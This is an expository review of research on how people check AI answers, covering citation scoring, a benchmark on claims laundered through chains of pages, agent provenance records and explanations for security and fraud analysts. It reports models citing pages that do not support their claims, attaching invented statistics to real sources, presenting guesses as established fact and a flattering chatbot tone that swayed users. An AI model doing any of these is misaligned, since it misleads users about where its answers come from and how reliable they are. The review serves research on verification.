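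The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of written explanations in general. The researchers had told the model to justify each entry, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against them anyway. Participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they thought they were getting an independent check when they were usually reading a one-sided argument for the entry. A model that really checked the entries might do much better, but a product that asks a model to explain its own answer could easily have the same problem.

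Readers of the passages rejected more correct entries than readers of the full article, possibly because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an entry. The difference was clearest for entries that combined information from several places, such as a list of threats to an animal. The correct entry for the capercaillie, a bird, listed predators, shifts in spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks, and a reader might need most of the article to confirm it. On entries like these, readers of the full article were more accurate than readers of the explanation. They also scored higher than readers of the passages, but that difference could be due to chance. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the format made no clear difference to accuracy.

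A system could therefore show the passages first and keep the full document available for answers that draw on several parts of it. Irons and colleagues suggest this combination but didn't test it.

### Matching every claim to a paper

Readers given passages must still work out which part of the answer each one supports, and the passages don't show what the answer left out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to show both for answers to questions about scientific papers.

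Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks each paper into short claims that make sense on their own, and a search program attaches sentences from the paper as evidence. When the system answers a question, a model splits the answer into claims in the same way. It then selects the paper claims relevant to the question and pairs each one with any answer claim that means the same thing. Readers see the paired claims in teal and the relevant claims missing from the answer in red. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

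In tests on two existing datasets, the matching software recovered 62% and 88% of the claims already listed there, so a claim without a match may still be supported.

The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, and all but two had an advanced degree. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. One draft compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of the papers against criticism reviewers might make. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, in which clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the matching passage from the paper. The study therefore compared detailed sourcing with ordinary sourcing.

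PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they didn't edit its text more than they did with the simpler interface. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the final texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. The researchers' confidence in their work didn't change significantly either, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

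Some of the reasons were practical. Martin-Boyle and colleagues advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process a new question. Several people complained about the wait, and one about a cluttered screen on a small laptop. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another thought the system's output was not entirely accurate but was close enough to finish the task.

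These complaints make it hard to tell whether detailed sourcing fails to change behaviour or whether this version was too slow. The measure of reliance is also flawed because it counts how many words people changed, not whether the changes were improvements. A researcher who carefully checks a correct paragraph and leaves it alone gets the same score as one who never checks it. Nobody graded the finished texts for errors, so the study can't show whether the loss of trust was justified or whether more editing would have helped.

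The results may even describe unusually diligent users, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through without using the system's features. Outside the study, researchers who rush in the same way would still be among the system's users.

### Who decides to check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked generative AI output at least sometimes, for example by comparing it with other material online. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check. On average, though, respondents in that survey neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise.

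People who say they check answers "at least sometimes" may still leave many unchecked. They may also overstate how often they check, so Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record the pages that people opened. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For a question about which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the right answer was the Champawat tigress and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants could use any website or any other chatbot, and a button below the answer opened a web search for the question.

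Some people checked whatever the chatbot said, and others never did. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, especially how much they trusted them, and much less on the answer itself. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so participants who had caught the chatbot making mistakes might have reported less trust. Some who always checked did so because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot.

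People who did check rarely used the links that the chatbot always supplied, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited. Opening other AI tools or AI-written search summaries predicted higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary web pages didn't. This result may be specific to these questions, which the researchers chose partly because web pages gave conflicting answers. Participants who searched could easily land on a page that supported the wrong option.

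More people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers when it used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" than when its tone was neutral.

Prior knowledge could help people either by making them suspicious enough to check an answer or by letting them recognise an error without checking. There is some evidence that AI expertise helps. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. One possible reason is that people who know more about language models are less likely to think a chatbot's explanation shows how it reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly showing this, and three participants who strongly rejected the idea all knew a lot about language models.

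The evidence on the effect of subject knowledge is more limited. In *Show me the evidence*, people who knew something about a claim relied more on their own knowledge than people who had never heard of it, but they followed the AI about as often. Participants were confident that they already knew whether a claim was true in only 2.5% of cases, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

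Outside such tests, people seem to rely on what they know instead of opening a source. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people looking things up with ChatGPT and with Google. It records four instances of people verifying information against their own knowledge and three of people consulting another source, two of them by the same person. One participant accepted a suggestion after having "heard that mentioned elsewhere". A pharmacist who knows that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril can reasonably check an answer from memory, but someone who has merely heard a claim before could accept a popular myth the same way.

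The experiments by Kim, Warren, Irons and Yazan and their colleagues all tested members of the public. PaperTrail tested experienced researchers, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who knew the papers well. The participants knew how to read a scientific paper, but not necessarily whether its claims about Mars missions were right. Chanda and colleagues tested dermatologists on their own subject and found that they often mistook a passage on the right topic for supporting evidence. But the researchers gave them the passages and asked them to judge each one. We still don't know whether experts open sources more often than other people when nobody asks them to.

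Even people who check an AI's answers may not get an independent check. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot said they knew they had to check its answers. Many thought Copilot runs a web search and summarises the results, which is partly correct, since it can draw on Bing. They often checked its answers with the same search engine they believed it had used, where they could find the same page that a wrong answer had come from.

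## Tracing a claim back to its origin

Opening the source for an answer is the first step in tracing a claim to its origin. The page may not support the claim, and even if it does, it may repeat the claim from another source. Checking whether the page supports the claim is now largely automatic, but tracing the claim back through earlier sources is much harder.

### Splitting an answer and scoring its links

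Citation-checking software usually treats each sentence of an answer as one claim. The system in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) splits a report into sentences and matches each sentence to its link. If a passage has only one link, at the end, the system also applies it to the unlinked sentences before it. It then downloads each linked page, and a language model compares the page with the sentence. PaperTrail, the system tested at NASA, splits text into smaller claims, because one sentence can contain two facts and a source may support only one of them.

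Researchers summarise the results with two scores:

- Citation recall = claims that their cited sources support ÷ claims that need a citation
- Citation precision = citations that are relevant to their claim ÷ all citations

In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, a judging model first sets aside introductions and recaps, which don't need a citation. A claim that needs a citation but has none gets a recall score of 0.

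In an invented example, the pharmacy's assistant writes "Here is what to take tonight", which needs no source, followed by four claims.

| Claim | Cited source | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective | Lisinopril leaflet; page of back exercises | The leaflet does, the exercise page doesn't |
| Taking both can strain the kidneys | Lisinopril leaflet | Yes |
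| Adults on lisinopril can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day | Paracetamol leaflet | Partly: it gives the limit but doesn't mention lisinopril |
| Most back pain improves within a few weeks | None | No |

The sources fully support two of the four claims, so recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. For precision, *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a citation if the passage supports some key points of the claim. Three of the four citations pass, so precision is 75%. A rule requiring full support would give 50% for the same answer, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

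Both scores measure an answer only against its own sources. An answer that accurately repeats a mistake in a leaflet gets full marks, and so does one that makes a single well-sourced claim but leaves out the risk to the kidneys.

### Support and use

A model can add citations as it writes, by putting the number of a search result after a sentence. Alternatively, a program can take the finished answer and look for a passage that matches each claim. Onweller and colleagues mention a comparison of the two methods that found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how often the citations are correct.

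A search run after the model has answered may find an excellent source that the model never read, so the link isn't evidence of where the answer came from. A citation added during writing doesn't prove the answer's origin either, because a model can write what it learned in training and then attach a page that seems to fit. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's parameters don't link back to the training data by default.

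*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace the work of AI agents, separates evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has wrongly stored a note that the customer has kidney disease. The assistant rules out ibuprofen because of this note but cites the lisinopril leaflet, which does support the advice. Nobody would notice the error until the customer stopped taking lisinopril and the assistant still refused to suggest ibuprofen.

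### How often the source supports the claim

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. The table shows six of the models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
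| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore nearly always find something that looks right. The reader has to read more closely to notice when it doesn't support the claim, and even Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists often got this wrong. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

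More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Another possibility is that a model with only two tool calls sticks to simple claims that are easy to source.

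These figures may overstate the problem. The judging model failed a claim whenever it was uncertain, and applying one link to several earlier sentences can attach a source to a claim the writer never meant it to cover. The model that judged relevance also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the model that judged support had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

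Results differ considerably in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that in a 2025 benchmark, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark built from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall, which also counts missing citations, in three leading open-source research systems. The systems scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%.

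The share of citations that don't support their claim ranges from 6% to 61% for well-known commercial models, depending on the model and the study. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark that produced the 94% figure, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Different scoring rules probably explain a good part of it.

### A short passage that gives the same answer

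*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) proposes testing whether the same model gives the same answer when it reads only a given passage, rather than checking whether the passage supports the answer.

The idea comes partly from a project on police records in California, where journalists want the names of officers who used force. The files total 1.5 million pages. When a model reads a 35-page document and returns a name, a journalist may have to read the whole document to confirm it.

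Part of a text is a "verifiable provenance" for a model's answer if the model, given only that part and the same question, gives the same answer as it did from the full text, or one with the same meaning. The provenance is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

Trying every combination of *n* sentences would take 2ⁿ runs of the model. Starting from the full text and deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours on a typical scientific paper. The faster method, called BLIP, works in two stages:

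1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the original answer comes back. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search.
2. It deletes sentences from the selected blocks, first one, then two, then four at a time, as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, it restores those sentences and goes back to deleting one. It repeats this until it can't remove any more.

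Across five collections of questions, the remaining passage averaged 3% to 11% of the text. Finding it took 1.1 to 1.4 times the resources used to ask the original question.

Lin and colleagues also asked the models themselves to pick out the sentences an answer was based on. The selection reproduced the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. They say that roughly half of these selections failed, but their figures give failure rates of 26% to 47%, averaging about 36%. All three models are old, and current ones may do better. BLIP's passages pass this test every time, but only because the search continues until it finds one that passes.

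Passing doesn't prove that the answer is right or that the passage is a good reason for it. Wrong answers also have passages that reproduce them. If the question is when a scientific paper came out, the model might get the right year from a reference list entry for a different paper. If the question is the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone could pass.

Reproducing the answer from a passage alone also doesn't prove that the model used that passage when it had the full document. An officer's name may appear in both a court report and an incident summary, and the model could reproduce the answer from either, whichever one it originally used. A model that learned the answer in training might even reproduce it from a sentence that has little to do with the question. This is a particular concern for the test's questions about Wikipedia articles.

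Better evidence for the method comes from questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows contained the answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for at least 96% of questions, compared with 58% to 83% when models chose the rows themselves. In one study, eight people rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages a search program picked by similarity. These ratings don't measure whether the passages helped anyone catch a wrong answer. One passage listed a "reporting officer" under "use of force details", which was enough for the model to name the officer but left people unsure whether that officer had used force.

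### Many pages, one guess

Even a passage that clearly supports a claim may only be repeating someone's guess. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether models notice this. In one case, the question is when the invented town of Veramoor was founded. A wiki page gives the year 1204 and cites a second page, which cites a third, and so on:

wiki page → second page → third page → fourth page → anonymous forum post

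The person who wrote the forum post admits to guessing the year, 1204. GPT-4o mini reported that the date was "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess. An answer that cited all the pages could score 100% on both recall and precision, because every page gives that year.

Two other patterns hide the origin differently. In a "star", every page cites the origin directly. For example, four pages confidently state that an invented alloy melts at 924°C, and all of them cite a blog whose author had melted scraps in a garage furnace and was going by "gut". In "fake corroboration", one page cites a second and another cites a third. These seem to be two separate lines of evidence, but both lead to the same origin.

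Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 cases like these, along with 96 controls in which at least two independent records supported the claim. They counted a model as "laundering" a claim if it presented a guess as an established fact.

They also directly tested whether models could tell first-hand evidence from relayed evidence. A witness told one person, who told another, for up to six steps, and the model had to say how each person learned the fact. Only the first listener had a first-hand report. The model read each chain once as shuffled sentences and once as a plain list of who told whom. Each format included 60 relayed reports that the model could mistake for first-hand ones.

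| Model | Guesses laundered | Controls accepted | Relayed reports called first-hand (sentences) | Relayed reports called first-hand (list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% | 44 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 100% | 20 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 15 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 8 | 0 |
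| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0 | 0 |

The strongest models made no mistakes on the first-hand test. A harder version used more natural prose and added a competing chain that named a different culprit. In that version, o3, Sonnet and Opus still never called a relayed report first-hand, while GPT-4.1, Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini did so for 33% to 55% of the relayed reports.

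A model could recognise that a claim was poorly sourced and still present it as established. When asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak cases as resting on a single unverified origin or on circular reporting. It then wrote a short briefing on each case and answered the question from the briefing, without the source pages. It presented 76 of the 100 claims as established, but only three when it was given its own label along with the briefing.

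The models followed wrong labels just as readily, so labelling only shifts the decision about whether a claim is established to the model that writes the label. In another run, a weaker model mislabelled some of the guesses as having independent sources, and the models that received those labels presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 answers.

A low laundering rate can also make a model seem better at tracing claims than it is. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, giving the pages either one shared origin or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. The figures were 53 and 62 for Sonnet, and 68 and 75 for Haiku. Sonnet and Haiku had apparently been reacting to phrases like "just a hunch" in the original post, not to the chain of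 citations, so a guess that sounded confident would fool them more easily.

The laundering rates depend on who wrote the cases. Among the models that laundered often, the average rate fell from 67% to 31% and 39% when other AI models wrote the cases. The cases also show which page cites which, but on the real web a system often has to infer copying from dates and similar wording.

Jiao and colleagues tested 20 documented incidents from the web, including the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. Adding a page that explained where the claim came from reduced these counts to one for GPT-4o mini and zero for Opus. The researchers traced the page histories of ten incidents, and in six of them the Wikipedia article where the claim first appeared later cited pages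 that had copied it. One claim originally carried a "citation needed" flag, which the copies left out.

### What an AI agent has to record

An AI agent adds steps between a claim and its origin, because it searches, uses tools, stores notes and may pass its findings to other agents. Tracing a claim through these steps requires a record made as they happen. According to Wang and colleagues, such a record can include the user's instructions, intermediate claims and the final answer. Four other kinds of entry would matter for the pharmacy's assistant.

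| What the agent records | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Searches and the pages they returned | The assistant looked up a drug with a similar name |
| Tool calls and their outputs | The interaction checker gave a warning, and the assistant ignored it |
| Notes read from and written to memory | The false note about kidney disease came from another customer's conversation |
| Messages between agents | One agent mentioned a dose limit, and the next left it out |

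The record has to list events and show how its entries are related, for example that a page supports or contradicts a claim, or that one note comes from another. Otherwise, readers can't tell which page supports which claim.

Hirsch and colleagues used such records to find where citations go wrong in the three open-source research systems. In each system, searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" agent assembles the final report. The method starts with a faulty sentence in the report and works backwards, comparing each agent's output only with what that agent received. It distinguishes four mistakes:

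- The agent writes something that its input doesn't support.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It uses cited input but leaves out the citation.
- It includes some of the necessary citations but not all.

In AI-Q, Nvidia's system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agents. Much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report, so an auditor who looked only for the least accurate agent would miss the main source of the report's errors. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations, and the rest were unsupported statements.

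Of the other two systems, MS-Agent sometimes cited an internal note, which readers can't open, instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sampled output, compared with 62% when AI-Q's searcher summarised several documents together. Agents therefore seem particularly prone to mistakes when combining sources. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6%, but the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were three to four points. The tracing method also makes mistakes, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences.

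The chain can also break outside the agents. Web pages change or disappear, so the record should keep a copy of each page as the agent saw it. Someone could alter the record afterwards, and Wang and colleagues found few systems that report any way to detect this. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain.

### What a lay reader and an auditor could do with the record

A lay reader won't go through an agent's log but could use one line drawn from it, such as "Five pages give this date, and all of them rely on one anonymous forum post", which is more informative than any of the five links. This line should appear next to the answer, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. It should also link to the forum post, because people may follow a wrong label as readily as the models did. A lay reader can recognise an admission in the post that its author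 was guessing, but probably couldn't tell whether two laboratory reports were independent, and would have to rely on the system or ask an expert.

An auditor with access to the full record could compare each sentence with the saved copy of its source, then follow the messages back to the agent that introduced an error. The auditor could also test whether the model used an item by deleting it from the saved input and running the same version of the model again. If the pharmacy's assistant starts to allow ibuprofen once the note about kidney disease is deleted, the note was affecting its advice, regardless of which sources the answer cited. The auditor can then look for every other answer that relied on the same note. This requires the pharmacy to keep detailed records of its customers' health, and Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy among the problems still to solve.

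## Explaining alerts to security and fraud analysts

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, search records similar to those an auditor uses. They usually have a few minutes per case, while an auditor might spend a day tracing one wrong answer. The analysts know networks and attackers well, but often know little about the AI that flags suspicious activity or explains it to them.

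### How an alert reaches an analyst

Laptops, servers and firewalls log events such as logins and file transfers, and send the logs to a central platform. The platform puts them in a common format, adds details such as who owns each machine, and raises an alert when events match a rule or a model flags them as unusual. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it needs action. Often it doesn't, because something harmless set it off, such as the company's own security scanner looking for weaknesses.

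Most security operations centers (SOCs) divide the work into three tiers. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts and pass on the serious ones, tier 2 analysts investigate those, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden attacks and improve the detection rules (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, *Too Much to Trust?*, 2025). The paper cites an average of 3,832 alerts per SOC per day, of which analysts ignore 62%. If ten analysts each spent eight hours a day only on triage, they would have about 75 seconds per alert, and an explanation that took a minute to read would use most of that time.

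### How well analysts explain their own decisions

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how well analysts triage alarms and explain their decisions without AI. They gave 12 analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to work through six real cases from that SOC, using their usual tools. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why.

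They made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). They gave a reason for 57 of those 60 decisions, but only 22 of the reasons (39%) were correct.

The gap between correct decisions and correct reasons varied a lot between cases. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm from a scheduled security scan, and eight of them named the scan as the cause. Eleven correctly dismissed an alarm about software developers' network traffic, but only one gave the real reason, that a company firewall rule allowed developers' tests. Another wrote "download Ubuntu". That described the traffic fairly, but this SOC treats such downloads as suspicious, so it was a reason to investigate.

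Experience didn't predict the quality of the reasons. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. With only 12 people, none of whom had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, the study can't rule out that experience helps. The three strongest participants came from different backgrounds, but they all compared several parts of the log and looked machines up in the company's asset database. Other participants complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that database.

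The 39% figure partly reflects strict grading. The researchers wanted reasons that would be useful to a colleague, so they rejected true but uninformative ones, such as that the security software had recognised a tool as malicious. Some analysts may also have known the cause but expressed it badly. And the paper lists one of the six cases as a false alarm in a table but as a true alarm in a footnote.

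Still, many analysts seem to reach the right decision partly by instinct, and they often don't record a reason. An AI that named the right cause could supply one. But analysts without a clear reason of their own have nothing to compare the AI's reason with, so they could copy a wrong one straight into the case notes.

### How SHAP and LIME score an alert

Two of the most widely used feature attribution methods are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Both can explain a model without access to its internals.

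Suppose a model scores how suspicious a login is, from 0 to 1, using only two features.

| Unfamiliar network address | Large data transfer afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

A login with both features scores 0.90, which is 0.80 more than an ordinary login. SHAP divides this 0.80 between the features. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score:

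- Address first: the address adds 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30), then the transfer adds 0.60 (from 0.30 to 0.90).
- Transfer first: the transfer adds 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20), then the address adds 0.70 (from 0.20 to 0.90).

The address gets (0.20 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.45, and the transfer gets (0.60 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.35. Together they add up to the full 0.80. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to score, so the software usually avoids scoring them all.

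LIME instead looks for a simple formula that imitates the model near this particular alert. It makes altered copies of the alert, has the model score them, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Suppose the original counts fully, a copy with one feature changed counts half, and a copy with both changed counts a quarter. The formula that fits best is then:

score ≈ −0.12 + 0.53 (if the address is unfamiliar) + 0.43 (if there is a large transfer)

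LIME gives the address a weight of 0.53 and the transfer a weight of 0.43. Its formula predicts an impossible score of −0.12 for an ordinary login, but it only has to be accurate near the alert, where it predicts 0.84 and the model's actual score is 0.90.

The two methods can even differ on whether a feature counts for or against an alert. Suppose that, in another model, a large transfer raises the score by 0.30 if the address is familiar and lowers it by 0.20 if it is unfamiliar. For an alert with a large transfer and an unfamiliar address, SHAP gives the transfer +0.05, while LIME, with the same weights as before, gives it −0.03. Neither result is a mistake. They differ because SHAP weights the familiar and unfamiliar cases equally here, while LIME gives more weight to the unfamiliar case, which matches the alert.

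Neither number tells the analyst whether anyone has broken in.

### One alert explained in three ways

Rastogi and colleagues include a short example log in which someone connects remotely to a company's network as the user "jsmith". The three explanations below are illustrations based on that login. The feature scores are the SHAP values from the first model above.

| Form | What the analyst sees |
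|---|---|
| Feature scores | Suspicion: 0.90. Unfamiliar address: +0.45. Large transfer: +0.35. |
| Written summary | An attacker guessed jsmith's password, logged in from an unfamiliar address and stole 50 MB of data. |
| Root cause with log entries | Possible cause: someone else has jsmith's password.<br>14:05:31 and 14:05:45: logins as jsmith from 198.51.100.23 fail.<br>14:06:15: a login from the same address succeeds.<br>14:07:00: that address starts sending data to the internal machine 10.0.0.72.<br>14:08:10: warning of a 50 MB transfer from that address to the same machine.<br>Not known: whether jsmith made the login. |

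The summary is the easiest to read, but it is wrong about the data. The log lists the outside address as the source and the company's machine as the destination, so the data went into the network, not out of it. An intruder might have been installing tools, or jsmith might have mistyped the password twice in a hotel and then uploaded a presentation.

The feature scores show only that a transfer was large, so an analyst can't use them to find the summary's mistake. An analyst who thinks to check the transfer's direction in the log entries will find it. The entries also show that the next step is to ask jsmith.

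### Explanation tools in use

In a pilot presented at the network security conference NDSS, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories recorded how analysts used AI explanations in their normal security software. The analysts made little use of the explanations, and the tools didn't make their decisions more accurate. The software collected the data in the background, so these findings don't depend on analysts' opinions of the tools. But explanations can't improve decisions if people ignore them, so the pilot is better evidence about whether these tools fitted the job than about whether better explanations would help.

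*More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes difficulties that analysts had with SHAP and LIME. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh, Li and colleagues added both methods to a tool for analysts who test software. A model predicted whether a file of Python code contained machine learning, and SHAP and LIME highlighted the words that counted for or against its prediction. Sometimes SHAP marked words as strongly supporting the prediction while LIME marked the same words as strongly contradicting it. This can happen when both methods are working properly, as the example above shows, but it confused the analysts. Analysts also tended to expect the highlights to retrain the model and correct its mistakes.

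The highlights helped people question the model. One person asked whether it should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python programs. A developer could act on that question, but it doesn't settle whether a particular file contains machine learning.

People struggled to understand the SHAP explanations, but they found it helpful to have any explanation, and it made them more confident about using AI. Suh and colleagues reported early impressions from demonstrations, not a formal evaluation, and sorting code files is a different task from triaging alerts. But analysts who misread SHAP on a code file would probably misread it on a login too.

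### What analysts in different roles prefer

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about the explanations they wanted.

| Tier | People interviewed | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | A short summary, known signs of an attack and a recommended action |
| 2 | 11 | An account of how alerts from different systems fit together |
| 3 | 4 | Details of how the model works, how uncertain it is and how it behaves over time |

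Few interviewees mentioned using detailed feature charts while working on a live alert. Interviewees wanted context. For example, one manager wanted to know what a 92% confidence figure was based on, such as similar past incidents. Some analysts with more than three years' experience had little use for step-by-step guidance but thought it would help newcomers.

Rastogi and colleagues propose a system, CORTEX, that would follow these preferences by showing tier 1 analysts a summary and higher tiers more detail. This would save time, but it could keep the evidence from tier 1 analysts, who decide whether anyone else sees the alert. If one of them dismisses the jsmith alert after reading a bad summary, tier 2 never sees the log entries. A safer version would keep the main log entries one click away for everyone.

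The paper unintentionally shows how easily a readable explanation can contain a mistake. One of its sample explanations labels a break-in with the code for the Windows command shell in a public catalogue of attack techniques. But the log lines beside it contain the command "su" and the terminal name "/dev/pts/0", which belong to Linux and similar systems. A tier 3 analyst might notice the mismatch, but a newcomer probably wouldn't.

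The participants were willing to accept output from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One reasoned that if extra information was right 60% of the time, it would still save time 60% of the time. This reasoning holds only if the analyst can tell which 60% is right without spending the saved time on checking.

All of this is about what analysts say they want. Rastogi and colleagues also mention a trial in which CORTEX cut the average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but they don't report how many analysts took part or whether their decisions were right.

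In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) measured accuracy as 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation of the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
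| The AI's confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 |

Oddly, the best format combines the two worst ones. Perhaps people opened the written reason only when they had doubts, and then read it more carefully. But each participant judged only four alerts in each format, and nobody worked without an explanation. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI was right, so we can't tell whether participants caught more of its errors or just followed good advice more often.

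Novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, still recommends them as the main format for junior analysts. Written reasons are quick to read, but according to the paper they are also the format most likely to mislead junior analysts.

### Fraud review under realistic conditions

Fraud analysts do a similar job, approving or declining online orders that a model flags as suspicious. Two experiments with professional fraud analysts tested feature attribution more directly than any of the SOC studies.

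*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested SHAP, LIME and a third attribution method on real transactions. Analysts saw the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, then with both the score and an explanation. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the loss. A company that compared only the last two stages would have seen accuracy rise and concluded that explanations work.

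*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) modified that experiment to better match the real job. For example, it counted the money lost through wrong decisions, since approving a fraudulent $2,000 order does more damage than approving a $20 one. It found no evidence that the three methods added anything useful.

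The small benefit in the first experiment disappeared under more realistic conditions, and the Sandia pilot also found no benefit. These results don't prove that feature attribution never helps fraud analysts, but anyone who wants to give analysts SHAP charts should have to show that the charts improve decisions.

### Incident summaries written with a language model

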